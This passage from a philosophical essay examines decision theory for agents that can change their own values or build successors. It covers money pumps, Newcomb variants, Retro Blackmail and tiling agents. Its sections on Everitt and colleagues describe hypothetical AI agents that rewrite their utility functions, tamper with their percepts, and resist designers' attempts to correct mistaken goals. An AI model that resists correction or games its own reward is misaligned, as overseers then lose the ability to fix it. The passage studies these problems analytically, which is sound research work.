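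and refusing is worth 0. Accepting therefore passes the test as long as p is no more than 2/3. An agent that knows about all four offers in advance can start round the circle expecting to stop halfway, and then not stop.

An agent that follows the present-values rule with foresight refuses the first offer. By u, refusing is worth 10, while accepting is worth −2 if the agent stops at Y and 6 if it goes all the way round. The agent would change its values and stop at Y only if it were paid more than 12, and by u that payment would leave it better off than refusing.

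The protection is fairly general. As long as the agent keeps u, its later selves rank outcomes as it does, so it can expect them to keep refusing bad offers. It will give up u only if it expects an outcome that u ranks at least as high as the outcome of keeping u. This assumes that its values change only when it chooses to change them and that its predictions are right. It also assumes that its choice isn't evidence about the state of the world, since in the Utility Cycle a chooser can lose money without any change in her values.

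### Would a stability condition or a tie-break help?

Spencer's stable maximization, applied to values instead of to who exists, doesn't stop the agent. If the agent changes to u′, changing has the highest value in the actual row, which is also that option's own row, so changing is obligatory, given that the agent does it. Likewise, if the agent keeps u, keeping u is obligatory. An agent that completes the cycle therefore does what the principle requires at every step.

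The agent does better if it always keeps its present values when both keeping and changing them pass the self-conditional test. It would then refuse the first offer and lose nothing. But this tie-break gives the present values a special status, which the self-conditional rule was supposed to avoid. It also doesn't apply when neither option passes, as with Pettigrew's novelist Cheragh. Writing her book would raise her literary standards, so that she would wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. The present-values rule does apply here, and under it she should write the book if it is worth the effort by her present standards.

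Alternatively, the agent could choose the passing option with the highest value on the diagonal, as Schwarz's stricter rule does. In the first table, it keeps u because 10 is greater than 8. It couldn't complete the cycle with other numbers either, because the two changes require incompatible conditions. It would accept the first only if the value of Y by u′, minus two units, were at least the value of X by u, and the second only if the value of X by u, minus two units, were at least the value of Y by u′.

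This tie-break depends on a common scale for the two sets of values, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to that problem. If Y were worth 20 by u′, the agent would change its values and keep the new ones, because 18 is more than 10. It wouldn't lose anything by cycling, but it would give up X for values whose main attraction is their larger numbers.

### Agents that can rewrite their utility functions

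Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study what artificial agents would do if they could change themselves without limit. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. Everitt and colleagues formalize this argument and look for cases in which it fails.

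In their model, an agent acts at each time step and the environment responds with a percept, which is what the agent observes. The agent's policy specifies an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. One part of each action does something in the world, and the other selects the policy the agent will follow at the next step. In a second version, the agent instead selects its next utility function and then follows the policy that is best according to that function. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts it by a factor γ, which is less than 1, for every step of delay.

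Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for an agent to calculate the value of an action. Let h′ be the history after the action and the next percept, u_t the agent's present utility function and u_{t+1} the one it will have after the action. Let π be its present policy and π_{t+1} its policy after the action. V is the value of everything that comes later. Its superscript is the policy the agent expects to be in use, and the subscript t means that the agent still judges what happens by u_t.

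Hedonistic: E[u_{t+1}(h′) + γ V^π(h′)]

Ignorant: E[u_t(h′) + γ V_t^π(h′)]

Realistic: E[u_t(h′) + γ V_t^{π_{t+1}}(h′)]

| Agent | How it judges the future | Whose later choices it expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the utility function it will have at each step | those of its present policy | seeks utility functions that are easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | by its present utility function | those of its present policy | is indifferent to modifying itself |
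| Realistic | by its present utility function | those of the policy it will then have | makes only harmless changes |

The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every history a utility of 1. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any agent can get. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to install such a function. It no longer has any reason to win at chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving so that nobody can restore the old function. The result is the same if the agent correctly predicts how its policy will change.

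The ignorant agent judges the future by its original goals but overlooks that a new policy will make the later choices. It therefore assigns the same value to two actions that differ only in the policy they install. As a result, it may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

The realistic agent avoids both mistakes. Let Q_1 be the realistic value of an action by the agent's first utility function, and suppose that its first policy π_1 maximizes this value. Theorem 16 states that, for every history h that the agent actually reaches and whatever policy π_t it has by then,

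Q_1(h, π_t(h)) = Q_1(h, π_1(h))

So however the agent has changed itself, it acts as well by its original utility function as it would have if it had not.

At each step of the proof, suppose that the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a policy that would act badly after some percept. The agent's beliefs give every percept some probability, so this policy has a lower expected value than π_1, and choosing it would contradict the assumption that the agent is still acting optimally. An agent that starts with an optimal policy will therefore only ever install policies that act optimally in the situations it reaches. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is stronger than Bill Hibbard's earlier result, which showed only that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself.

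### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only to histories that the agent reaches by following its policies, so a later policy might contain terrible instructions for situations that never arise. The theorem also does not prevent an agent from tampering with its percepts, so the chess player might still alter the board program to make it report victories. Finally, the agent has to know which of its actions would modify it, though Everitt and colleagues would like agents to be able to learn this instead.

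The most important assumption for other cases in decision theory is modification-independence, which requires that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the next percept depend on the modifications it has made. The four-unit example violates this assumption as it stands, because changing values has its own cost. If only the swaps cost anything, the realistic agent would still refuse to change its values, and the full circle would cost two units.

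The assumption also excludes anyone who responds to how the agent has changed. Moe's drug works because the robber can see that Moe has stopped caring about threats. An agent who judges by his present values and predicts the robber's response will take the drug, even though he will be worse at pursuing his goals while it lasts. So the present-values rule supports keeping one's values only when other people don't react to a change in them.

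Everitt and colleagues define agents that closely parallel rules from the philosophical debate, though they don't make the comparison themselves. The realistic and ignorant agents both follow the present-values rule, but only the realistic agent uses foresight. The hedonistic agent resembles a follower of the highest-satisfaction rule, except that it scores each step by the utility function it has at that step, rather than scoring the whole future by one resulting set of values.

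None of the three agents follows the self-conditional rule. If modifications are free, that rule would permit the chess player to install the function that assigns everything the same value. The changed agent would endorse the change only in the sense that no alternative is better by its new function. The rule would also permit the agent to keep wanting to win at chess, but someone who built it to play chess would want more assurance that it would keep that goal.

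Realistic agents also have drawbacks. An agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct the mistake. If it is supposed to learn better values by changing its utility function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It may also remove any instruction to explore that lowers its expected utility. Deborah seems right to protect her present values against a change she can foresee, but an agent with mistaken values would protect its own in the same way.

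### Small errors that grow

Theorem 16 requires the agent to optimize perfectly, which no agent in a complicated world could do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that, in the worst case, even a nearly perfect agent makes modifications that do more than slight harm.

They consider an agent whose choice at the start is worth at most ε less than the best one available. Suppose it gives control to a policy that, from step t onwards, will lose an amount δ. Seen from the first step, that loss is worth only γ^(t−1) · δ, and the agent's margin of error allows this to be as large as ε. So the loss from step t onwards can be as large as

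δ = ε / γ^(t−1)

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ), when there is nothing left to lose. For example, let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.01, which is a thousandth of the maximum of 10. By step 23 the possible loss has grown tenfold, to about 0.1, and by step 67 the guarantee is empty. An agent that couldn't modify itself, and whose choices always stayed within the same margin, would never lose more than 0.01 from any step onwards.

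These limits are averages over what the agent might observe, so even a very nearly optimal agent may have installed a policy that loses everything after a sufficiently improbable observation.

Mistakes in what the agent knows don't grow in the same way. If it optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With the same numbers, the limit is 0.2 at both step 1 and step 67. Tětek and colleagues find similar fixed limits for agents that have slightly inaccurate beliefs or discount the future too steeply. Such an agent keeps acting well by its own slightly mistaken standards, and it won't install a successor that does worse by them.

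How much the growing loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. Judged from the first step, with the discounting the agent applies then, the loss never exceeds ε, so an agent that really cared so little about the distant future would have nothing to regret. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to use discounting because long-term planning is hard to compute. In that case, the designers care about step 67 for its own sake, and the agent's small errors matter a great deal to them.

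Tětek and colleagues claim only that such an agent could deteriorate this badly, not that every one would. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no human steps in to correct it. Knowing about its own limitations might help the agent, but in their model its reasoning about those limitations is subject to the same errors as the rest of its reasoning.

### Changes that nobody chose

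Values also change without anyone deciding to change them, and the present-values rule doesn't prevent losses when they do. In an example of Pettigrew's, a friend has a spare ticket for each of two musicals tonight, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning I prefer *Hamilton*, so I pay a little to have that ticket instead of getting the other for free. By the afternoon I prefer *In the Heights* and pay again to switch, so I have paid twice for a ticket I could have had for nothing.

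Pettigrew uses this example to answer an objection Ahmed makes to Derek Parfit. Parfit thought it reasonable to care less about a future self the more weakly one is connected to it by memories, beliefs and character traits. These connections fade quickly at first and then more slowly. Much of what links me to myself a minute from now will be gone within an hour, but a year from now an extra hour will make hardly any difference. Someone who discounts the future in proportion to these connections will therefore often change which of two rewards they prefer as the rewards get closer. Ahmed objects that such a person can be exploited and is therefore irrational. Pettigrew replies that anyone whose preferences change for any reason can be exploited, so the objection would make every change of preference irrational.

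Pettigrew has his own theory to defend, on which people should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. In a later blog post, he describes the chooser as a collective of selves with different values. If people give the most weight to whichever self is present, their averages shift as time passes, and this makes them exploitable. Giving every self an equal and permanent weight would prevent this. But then people would have to give as much weight to a self fifty years away, whom they would hardly recognize, as to the self who is choosing. Equal weights would also often lead people to choose an option for the values it would give them, a problem Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection.

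Pettigrew accepts that nobody should choose a dominated option, but argues that being exploitable doesn't make someone irrational. Having preferences that change is not itself a choice of a dominated option. It would lead to one if somebody made me the right pair of offers, but I have no particular reason to expect those offers. And no other preferences would serve me better in every situation. If I had preferred *In the Heights* all day, I would have saved money on the two tickets. But if my friend had offered me only a single choice, in the morning, I would have ended up with the ticket I actually liked less at that time.

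Pettigrew then considers two ways philosophers have defended the Dutch book argument against a similar criticism. Some say that the bets merely reveal an inconsistency in a person's degrees of belief, and that this inconsistency makes the person irrational. But we already know that my morning and afternoon preferences conflict, and the question is whether that conflict is irrational.

Another defence is to score degrees of belief by how well they do on average over all the bets a person might face. Building on work by Mark Schervish, Pettigrew argues that if someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, there are others that are guaranteed to do better on average. This gives the person a good reason to obey those laws. But calculating the average requires a fixed utility function to measure the winnings, and someone whose preferences change doesn't have one. If my tastes change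 between morning and afternoon, my score depends on which tastes I use to measure the winnings.

The theatregoer can lose money even without being careless. In the original example, if I could foresee my change of taste, I would take the free *In the Heights* ticket in the morning and pay nothing. But suppose that both tickets are free, that I can exchange them for free in the afternoon, and that for $1 my friend will write my name on the *Hamilton* ticket so that I can't exchange it. In the morning I will pay the dollar, because otherwise I will end up at *In the Heights*. Yet I could have had *Hamilton* for free by taking that ticket and not exchanging it. Hedden's reply is available here, because nothing I can decide for free in the morning would stop me from making the exchange.

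A better answer to Pettigrew is to grant his point for changes that merely happen to people but deny it for changes they choose. An agent that edits its own values has selected its preferences, and it may have known exactly which offers were coming. It also doesn't need a neutral standpoint to see that the four-unit circle was a waste, because u and u′ both count what the agent spends, so the loss is four units under either. At every step the agent was concerned not to waste units, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, ongoing concerns of this sort can unify a person over time. If the agent's rule lets it go round the circle, that is a reason to add a tie-break or to judge by present values instead.

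This answer still doesn't show that the agent made a mistake at any one step. At the first offer, it may have thought that it would probably stop at Y, which was worth the cost by u′. Accepting was worse than refusing by u however things turned out, but a defender of the self-conditional rule doesn't think that u alone determines whether the agent should accept. If the agent does stop at Y, it has spent two units and has 8 by its new values, whereas keeping X would have given it 0. Its earlier self would have hated this result, but it is no longer a loss by both u and u′.

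## Whether a rule must recommend itself to its successor

An agent that keeps its values may still want its successor to choose by a different rule. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses this issue, drawing on a 1982 paper by Skyrms, who pointed out that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision. Skyrms called a rule self-recommending if someone using it to choose a rule would choose it again. Causal and evidential decision theory both sometimes fail this test, and some critics of both theories think a correct rule would always pass it.

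### Building before and after the prediction

Suppose the contestant in Newcomb's problem sends a successor to play in their place, and can design it to take either L or M. The successor will hand over whatever it wins.

If the predictor will examine the successor before filling the boxes, the successor's design affects what goes into them. A successor that takes L can expect to win $90 and one that takes M can expect to win $20, so a causal decision theorist builds one that takes L.

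Now suppose that the predictor filled the boxes last week, after examining the contestant and working out what kind of successor the contestant would build. Let s be the contestant's probability that the predictor foresaw L. Then

successor that takes L: 100s

successor that takes M: 110s + 10(1 − s) = 100s + 10

Building a successor that takes M pays $10 more whatever s is, so a causal decision theorist builds that one. An evidential decision theorist still builds one that takes L, because the expected payoff conditional on building it is $90, compared with $20 for one that takes M.

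Timing matters in the same way for ordinary deliberation. Neal points out that contestants need time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because anything they think before then could influence the prediction, in which case the two theories might no longer disagree.

### Son-of-CDT

A single successor may have to play both games, one against a predictor who has already examined its maker and one against a predictor who will examine the successor. The causal decision theorist must then compare four designs.

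| Box taken in the old game | Box taken in the new game | Value to a causal builder | Average winnings of those who build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | L | 100s + 100 | $110 |
| L | L | 100s + 90 | $180 |
| M | M | 100s + 30 | $40 |
| L | M | 100s + 20 | $110 |

The causal builder chooses the top row. The successor takes L only when the prediction depends causally on how its maker designed it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) states the general result that an agent following causal decision theory at time t should modify itself to always do what would have been best according to causal reasoning carried out at t. It will then do well in problems of this kind that begin after t, and badly in those that began earlier. According to a comment on the essay *can you control the past*, people have started calling this rule "Son-of-CDT".

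A causal decision theorist would not choose to build a functional decision theorist (the second row of the table), even though an agent that asks what its decision function should return does well against predictors. That successor has the highest average winnings, but it is worth $10 less to a causal builder, because handing over control now can't change a prediction that someone made last week.

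The successor won't be an evidential decision theorist either. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) uses a variant of the smoking example in which a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. A causal decision theorist would bind themselves in advance to take L, but has no reason to bind themselves to avoid gum, since that wouldn't remove the gene.

An agent can want different successors at different times even if its preferences stay the same. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Before the copying, an agent that follows causal decision theory should make itself cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and it will get 2 instead of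 1. After the copying, each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own. If p is the probability that the other cooperates, cooperating has an expected value of 2p and defecting has an expected value of 2p + 1, so a copy that still follows causal decision theory has no reason to make itself cooperate.

Causal decision theorists can reply that copying has turned one agent into two and that neither controls the other. Soares and Fallenstein agree that someone who could reprogram just one of the agents after the copying should make it defect, but they deny that an agent should reason this way when its opponent is bound to reach the same conclusion.

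The power to build a successor doesn't always protect a causal decision theorist from exploitation. On Monday, Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer can't control whether he will accept an offer on Tuesday. He expects to accept it and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays $0.20 to cancel it. Suppose he could instead design the agent that will respond to the offer. He could make it refuse, but the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the purchase is now under his control, so at least one of the boxes seems to him to be worth $0.50 more than it costs. He builds a successor that buys that box. If the seller predicts successors as accurately as she predicts him, he loses $0.25 on average.

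### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use an example with higher stakes to show why self-modification doesn't rescue a causal agent. An AI system has become rich by trading stocks, and a researcher has written a virus that would crash the market. The crash would cost the system and the researcher $150 million each. Once the researcher releases the virus, the system can stop it only by paying $100 million within 24 hours. The researcher can predict the system perfectly from its code, and will release the virus only if the system is going to pay.

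Once the virus is released, a causal agent will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher knows this and so releases the virus. But if the agent can modify itself before the researcher obtains its code, causal decision theory recommends that it make itself refuse to pay, and then it will never face the demand.

In what Soares and Fallenstein call the Retro Blackmail problem, the chance to modify comes too late for this:

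1. The researcher obtains the agent's original code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, has a chance to make itself refuse.
3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent will have taken that chance, and decides whether to release the virus.
4. If the virus is out, the agent pays or refuses.

The agent's possible losses are as follows.

| What the researcher infers from the original code | Agent stays willing to pay | Agent makes itself refuse |
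|---|---|---|
| It will refuse, so there is no virus | $0 | $0 |
| It will pay, so the virus is out | −$100 million | −$150 million |

The agent can no longer change its original code, so it treats the researcher's inference as fixed. If it assigns probability q to the bottom row, making itself refuse costs it an average of 50q million dollars and brings no benefit. It therefore stays willing to pay, unless it is certain that the researcher expects it to refuse. The researcher can work this out from the original code, and so releases the virus.

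If the agent is sure the bottom row is true, it will even pay up to $49 million to stop someone else from making it refuse, and so lose up to $149 million in all. An agent whose original code led it to make itself refuse would have lost nothing.

Acting earlier wouldn't help, because the agent has had its original code for as long as it has existed. Only its makers could have chosen different code. If they were causal decision theorists, they should have written code that makes the agent refuse, since the researcher would respond to what they wrote. The makers and the agent may therefore disagree about whether the agent should refuse, even if they want the same thing and follow the same rule.

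Choosing whole policies doesn't solve the problem either. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of causal decision theory that picks the best policy before considering the agent's observations. It refuses to pay in the simpler version of the case but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because no policy the agent could adopt would causally affect the original code. They think the agent needs to treat its decision and the researcher's inference as results of the same computation, as functional decision theory does.

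A causal decision theorist can answer that the stakes are higher than in Newcomb's problem but the argument is the same. Staying willing to pay is at least as good in both rows of the table, and the agent isn't to blame for the code it started with.

A different reply starts from Neal's view that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious too, and participants couldn't tell whether they were real or simulated. Neal concludes that causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box, since a simulated participant's choice affects what goes into the boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) asks whether causal decision theorists can use this kind of reasoning to defend the policy they would have committed to beforehand.

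The blackmailed agent could reason in the same way. Let r be its probability of being the researcher's simulation, and suppose that it cares about the real agent's money. If it is the simulation, making itself refuse keeps the virus from being released and saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it is the real agent, making itself refuse costs at most $50 million. So it should make itself refuse if 100r is more than 50(1 − r), that is, if r is above 1/3. But this reply works only if the researcher has to run something like the agent's thoughts. If the researcher could instead prove from the code what the agent will do, the agent would have no reason to think it might be a simulation.

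### What an evidentialist would build

Soares and Fallenstein say that evidential decision theory is also unstable under self-modification, "for similar reasons", but they don't work through an example. The reason seems to be that an evidentialist, like a causalist, chooses an act based on what they have observed. Before observing anything, they may prefer a successor that ignores the observation and follows the best policy.

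Another of Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail cases shows how this happens. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts how the agent would respond to a request for $100 million. The researcher makes the request only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The researcher explains all this in the request but doesn't disclose which of the two situations the agent is in.

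An evidentialist who gets the message pays the $100 million, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, while refusing would be evidence of a $150 million loss. But the agent may have to choose a successor before any message arrives.

| Successor | If there is a scandal (0.4%) | If there is no scandal (99.6%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | loses $150 million, gets no message | gets the message, pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
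| Would refuse | gets the message, loses $150 million | loses nothing, gets no message | $0.6 million |

The choice of successor gives the evidentialist no evidence about the scandal, so the evidentialist builds a successor that would refuse. Causal decision theory does recommend itself in this case, because a causal agent favors refusing both before and after the message.

Meacham gives a simpler example from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. It is the original Newcomb's problem, except that both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000 and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An evidentialist who sees the contents takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the second box empty and the evidentialist gets $1,000. Before the prediction, the evidentialist would rather have a successor that takes only the second box, whatever it sees.

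### Must the correct rule endorse its own use?

Yudkowsky and Soares think these failures disqualify both theories. They give a theory credit for exposing its own flaws when it advises agents to stop using it as soon as possible, but they consider such a theory a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. They prefer to call a decision procedure rational only if the best theory of how to act endorses it.

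The opposing view is attributed to Simon Burgess, in a 2004 paper, and to James Joyce, in a 2015 conversation. Both accept that causal decision theory recommends replacing itself for future problems but not for those already under way, and hold that this inconsistency over time is rational.

The case for this reply is that a successor's rule can have effects apart from the choices it leads to. Moe's drug stops the robber's threats from working, but that doesn't show that Moe reasoned badly before taking it. A mind reader could offer $1,000,000 to anyone who follows evidential decision theory. Any other theory that takes consequences into account would then recommend switching, so no sensible theory can recommend itself in every situation.

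Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what it does in that problem. As far as they know, functional decision theory always recommends itself in such problems. They describe a blackmailer who threatens to cause $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000. A functional decision theorist who has received the threat still refuses, and wouldn't want to become a causal decision theorist to face it. She thinks that if her decision function returned "pay", blackmailers would target her more often. If the blackmailer sometimes threatens refusers by mistake, she still refuses as long as this happens less than one time in a thousand, since her average loss is then below $1,000.

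They admit that they don't have a precise definition of fairness. Suppose someone punishes every agent who acts the same way as a copy of a particular functional decision theorist. The theorist will always lose, while other agents may win. This seems unfair to her even though the punishment depends only on what agents do.

A causal decision theorist will also dispute whether Newcomb's problem is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is, because the predictor rewards any agent that predictably takes one box, however that agent decides. But the predictor fills the boxes before the agent acts, so it responds to the agent's disposition, which causal decision theorists evaluate separately from the act.

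Yudkowsky and Soares say that their other arguments have force because functional decision theorists end up with more. They imagine parents who believe in some other theory and have to hide decision theory textbooks from their daughter, in case she learns the theory they consider correct and does worse. Self-endorsement therefore matters to them mainly as a sign that a rule brings good results. Causal decision theorists don't accept judging a rule by how much its followers end up with, since this gives an agent credit for money that depended on an earlier prediction.

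Dominance can't settle the matter either, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, because each theory has its own version of dominance. M dominates L only for someone who holds the prediction fixed when comparing them, and a functional decision theorist doesn't.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) proposes a measure that makes the choice of standpoint explicit. It includes the rule an agent follows as a variable in a causal model, and scores a rule by how well people would do if everyone had to follow it, for example because of education or public policy. If the policy takes effect before a predictor examines anyone, it can change what goes into the boxes, so rules that tell people to take L will score higher. A causal decision theorist could use this score to decide what schools should teach, and still say that people should take M once the boxes are full.

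Burgess and Joyce's reply is therefore coherent, but it has a drawback for agents that can rewrite themselves. If causal decision theory is the correct rule, a self-modifying agent that starts out following it and expects to meet predictors will soon replace it. The theory would then explain why the agent chose its new rule, but wouldn't describe most of its later choices.

### Blaming the inability to bind oneself

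Another way to defend the standard theories is to blame the agent's circumstances. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne did this in 2004 with an example called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, an outcome worth −10.

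Accepting this piece can't change whether Eve takes finitely or infinitely many, whatever she does about the others. So she accepts it, and by the same reasoning accepts all the others. She ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything, or almost 1 by taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping. Causal decision theory therefore recommends that she use a different rule, under which she stops after finitely many pieces.

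Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think that Eve's only problem is that she can't irrevocably bind herself to a plan. Meacham generalizes their view into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham defines binding as having extra options that lead directly to the outcome of following a given strategy. Willpower isn't enough, because an agent with perfect willpower who always follows causal decision theory would still accept every piece.

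Meacham calls a rule self-recommending for someone if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest, given that person's beliefs and values. A strategy here specifies a choice for every possible decision problem. Meacham excludes people who expect to forget things, to change their values or to depart from the rule, since any of these could give them a reason to want a different strategy. Even with these exclusions, causal decision theory fails the test in Satan's Apple, and evidential decision theory fails it with transparent boxes.

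The Binding Principle would excuse both failures. If they could bind themselves, Eve would commit to stopping at some point, and the evidentialist would commit to taking only one box before she sees what the boxes contain. Each would then follow a strategy that her own rule ranks as highly as any other.

The principle also affects the argument that evidentialists are right because they end up richer. Causalists can answer with cases in which evidentialists end up poor, such as the one with transparent boxes. Arntzenius gave another, in which someone bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it.

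A causalist ignores the announcement, always bets on the Yankees, and expects to be $7 ahead after ten games. An evidentialist always bets on the Red Sox, because she prefers to win $2 if she hears that she will win and to lose $1 if she hears that she will lose. She expects to lose $7. But if the evidentialist could bind herself before hearing any announcement, she would choose the Yankees every time, so under the Binding Principle the example doesn't count against her theory. The causalist can't make the same defense in Newcomb's problem if the predictor acted before she was born, because nothing she can bind herself to will affect the boxes.

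The principle helps causal decision theory with unstable decisions. Meacham discusses Reed Richter's version of Death in Damascus, in which the man starts in the desert, an hour from either city, five hours before nightfall. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death will be waiting there, so he turns round. He spends four hours going back and forth before he has to hurry to the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go straight there.

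Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. Giving agents extra options changes the decision problem, and a theory's good advice in the new problem doesn't excuse its bad advice in the original one. Meacham accepts a weaker principle: a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories can avoid these results, including Meacham's own cohesive decision theory. So Meacham thinks all three problems still count against the standard theories: they fail to recommend themselves, causal decision theory can be unstable, and neither theory's followers always end up richer. Meacham allows that a standard theory may still be the best available. Cohesive decision theory has odd results too, such as advising an alcoholic to go to a bar because the best strategy would be to go there and not drink.

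An agent that can reliably rewrite itself actually has the extra options. It can make itself stop after a hundred pieces of apple or walk straight to Damascus, so these losses no longer give it a reason to abandon causal decision theory. But binding itself doesn't help against a prediction that someone made from its original code. In Retro Blackmail, a causal agent that can bind itself in any way it likes may still choose to remain willing to pay. Its rule then recommends itself by Meacham's definition, because it ranks no other strategy higher, but the agent still loses $100 million.

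### Rules that approve of themselves too easily

A rule can also pass the test because its standards are low. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected value reaches some threshold. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of $15 designs a successor that a predictor will examine before filling the boxes. A successor that takes L has an expected value of $90 and one that takes M has an expected value of $20, so both meet the threshold. The satisficer can therefore approve another satisficer like itself, even if it expects that successor to take M. It could also approve a successor that always looks for the best option.

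A stricter test would require a rule to approve only successors that follow the same rule. The satisficer fails this test, but some very bad rules pass it. In a different argument, Yudkowsky and Soares mention "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Someone who used it to choose among alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional decision theory would always pick alphabetical decision theory.

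Self-recommendation therefore can't show that a rule is correct, since the rule is being judged by its own standard. A rule's failure to recommend itself can be more informative. A causal decision theorist who builds a successor that takes L does so because, by a calculation she trusts, her own rule would win her $70 less. She can still attribute the difference to how the predictor responds to her rule.

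### What would a ratificationist build?

This question doesn't seem to have a published answer. Meacham mentions ratificationism only to say that it is also subject to decision instability, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that ratificationism leads an evidentialist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But we can apply the self-conditional rule to the cases above.

If the predictor is going to examine the successor, building one that takes L is worth 90 and building one that takes M is worth 20, whichever the builder supposes she will build, so only the first choice is ratifiable. If the predictor has already filled the boxes, the payoffs are the same as in the original problem, and only building a successor that takes M is ratifiable. So in Newcomb's problem a ratificationist builds what a causal decision theorist would. Her rule doesn't recommend itself either, because another ratificationist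 would take M even when the predictor is going to examine it.

This is compatible with Schwarz's proof that a plan passing the self-conditional test at the start will keep passing it, because the proof concerns plans that an agent carries out by choosing afresh at each step. A plan to take L in this way fails the test from the start, since a later choice of box can't affect an earlier prediction. Building a successor happens earlier and does affect the prediction. A ratificationist can therefore be consistent about her plans and still want a successor that follows a different rule.

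Retro Blackmail is the one case here in which a ratificationist might do better. If the researcher is perfect and she supposes that she makes herself refuse, she can be certain that there is no virus. Refusing and being willing to pay are then both worth 0, so refusing passes the test. If she supposes instead that she stays willing to pay, the virus is out, and being willing to pay is worth −$100 million while refusing is worth −$150 million. Staying willing to pay therefore passes too, and the bare rule permits either. Both Weirich's rule and Schwarz's stricter version would select refusing, because 0 is better than −$100 million.

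This advantage disappears if the researcher makes even rare mistakes. Suppose the researcher has a 1% chance of releasing the virus against an agent who has made herself refuse. Given that the agent has made herself refuse, refusing is worth −$1.5 million and being willing to pay is worth −$1 million. Refusing now fails the test, so she stays willing to pay, and the researcher can take $100 million from her as well.

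## Whether a chooser can trust a successor it cannot predict in detail

In most of the examples so far, the agent could work out what its successor would do. An agent that builds a successor to take L knows that it will take L, and backward induction also starts from what each later chooser will pick. But people often delegate to someone who reasons better than they do. If an agent could work out all of its successor's choices in advance, it could make those choices itself and wouldn't need the better reasoner.

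Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a more general limit in *Embedded Agency*. A real agent is part of its environment, so its model has to fit inside that environment and may have no room for a full copy of a more complicated successor. The agent also has to reason about itself as one more physical thing. Traditional theories instead treat an agent as standing outside its environment and able to model every detail of it.

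A chooser's inability to predict its successor in detail affects what a money pump proves. Gustafsson excuses victims who don't know which offers are coming, and a victim who knows the offers but can't compute a cleverer successor's responses seems to deserve the same excuse. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) raises a similar problem for Dutch books. The Dutch book argument assumes that the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor, but it is unclear what this means when the bookmaker can work out consequences that the bettor hasn't had time to reach.

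A maker can trust a successor whose choices it can't predict in detail, but it needs a justified belief about how well the successor chooses. Suppose one of three envelopes contains $90 and the others are empty. The maker thinks each envelope is equally likely to hold the money, and believes its successor will find the right one 80% of the time. The maker can't predict which envelope the successor will open, but it values leaving the choice to the successor at 0.8 × 90 = $72, compared with $30 for telling it to open a particular one.

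### When the maker needs a proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft. Its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed that a theory of such agents must allow for makers that can't predict their successors' actions and have to trust them on more abstract grounds. They called this the Vingean Principle.

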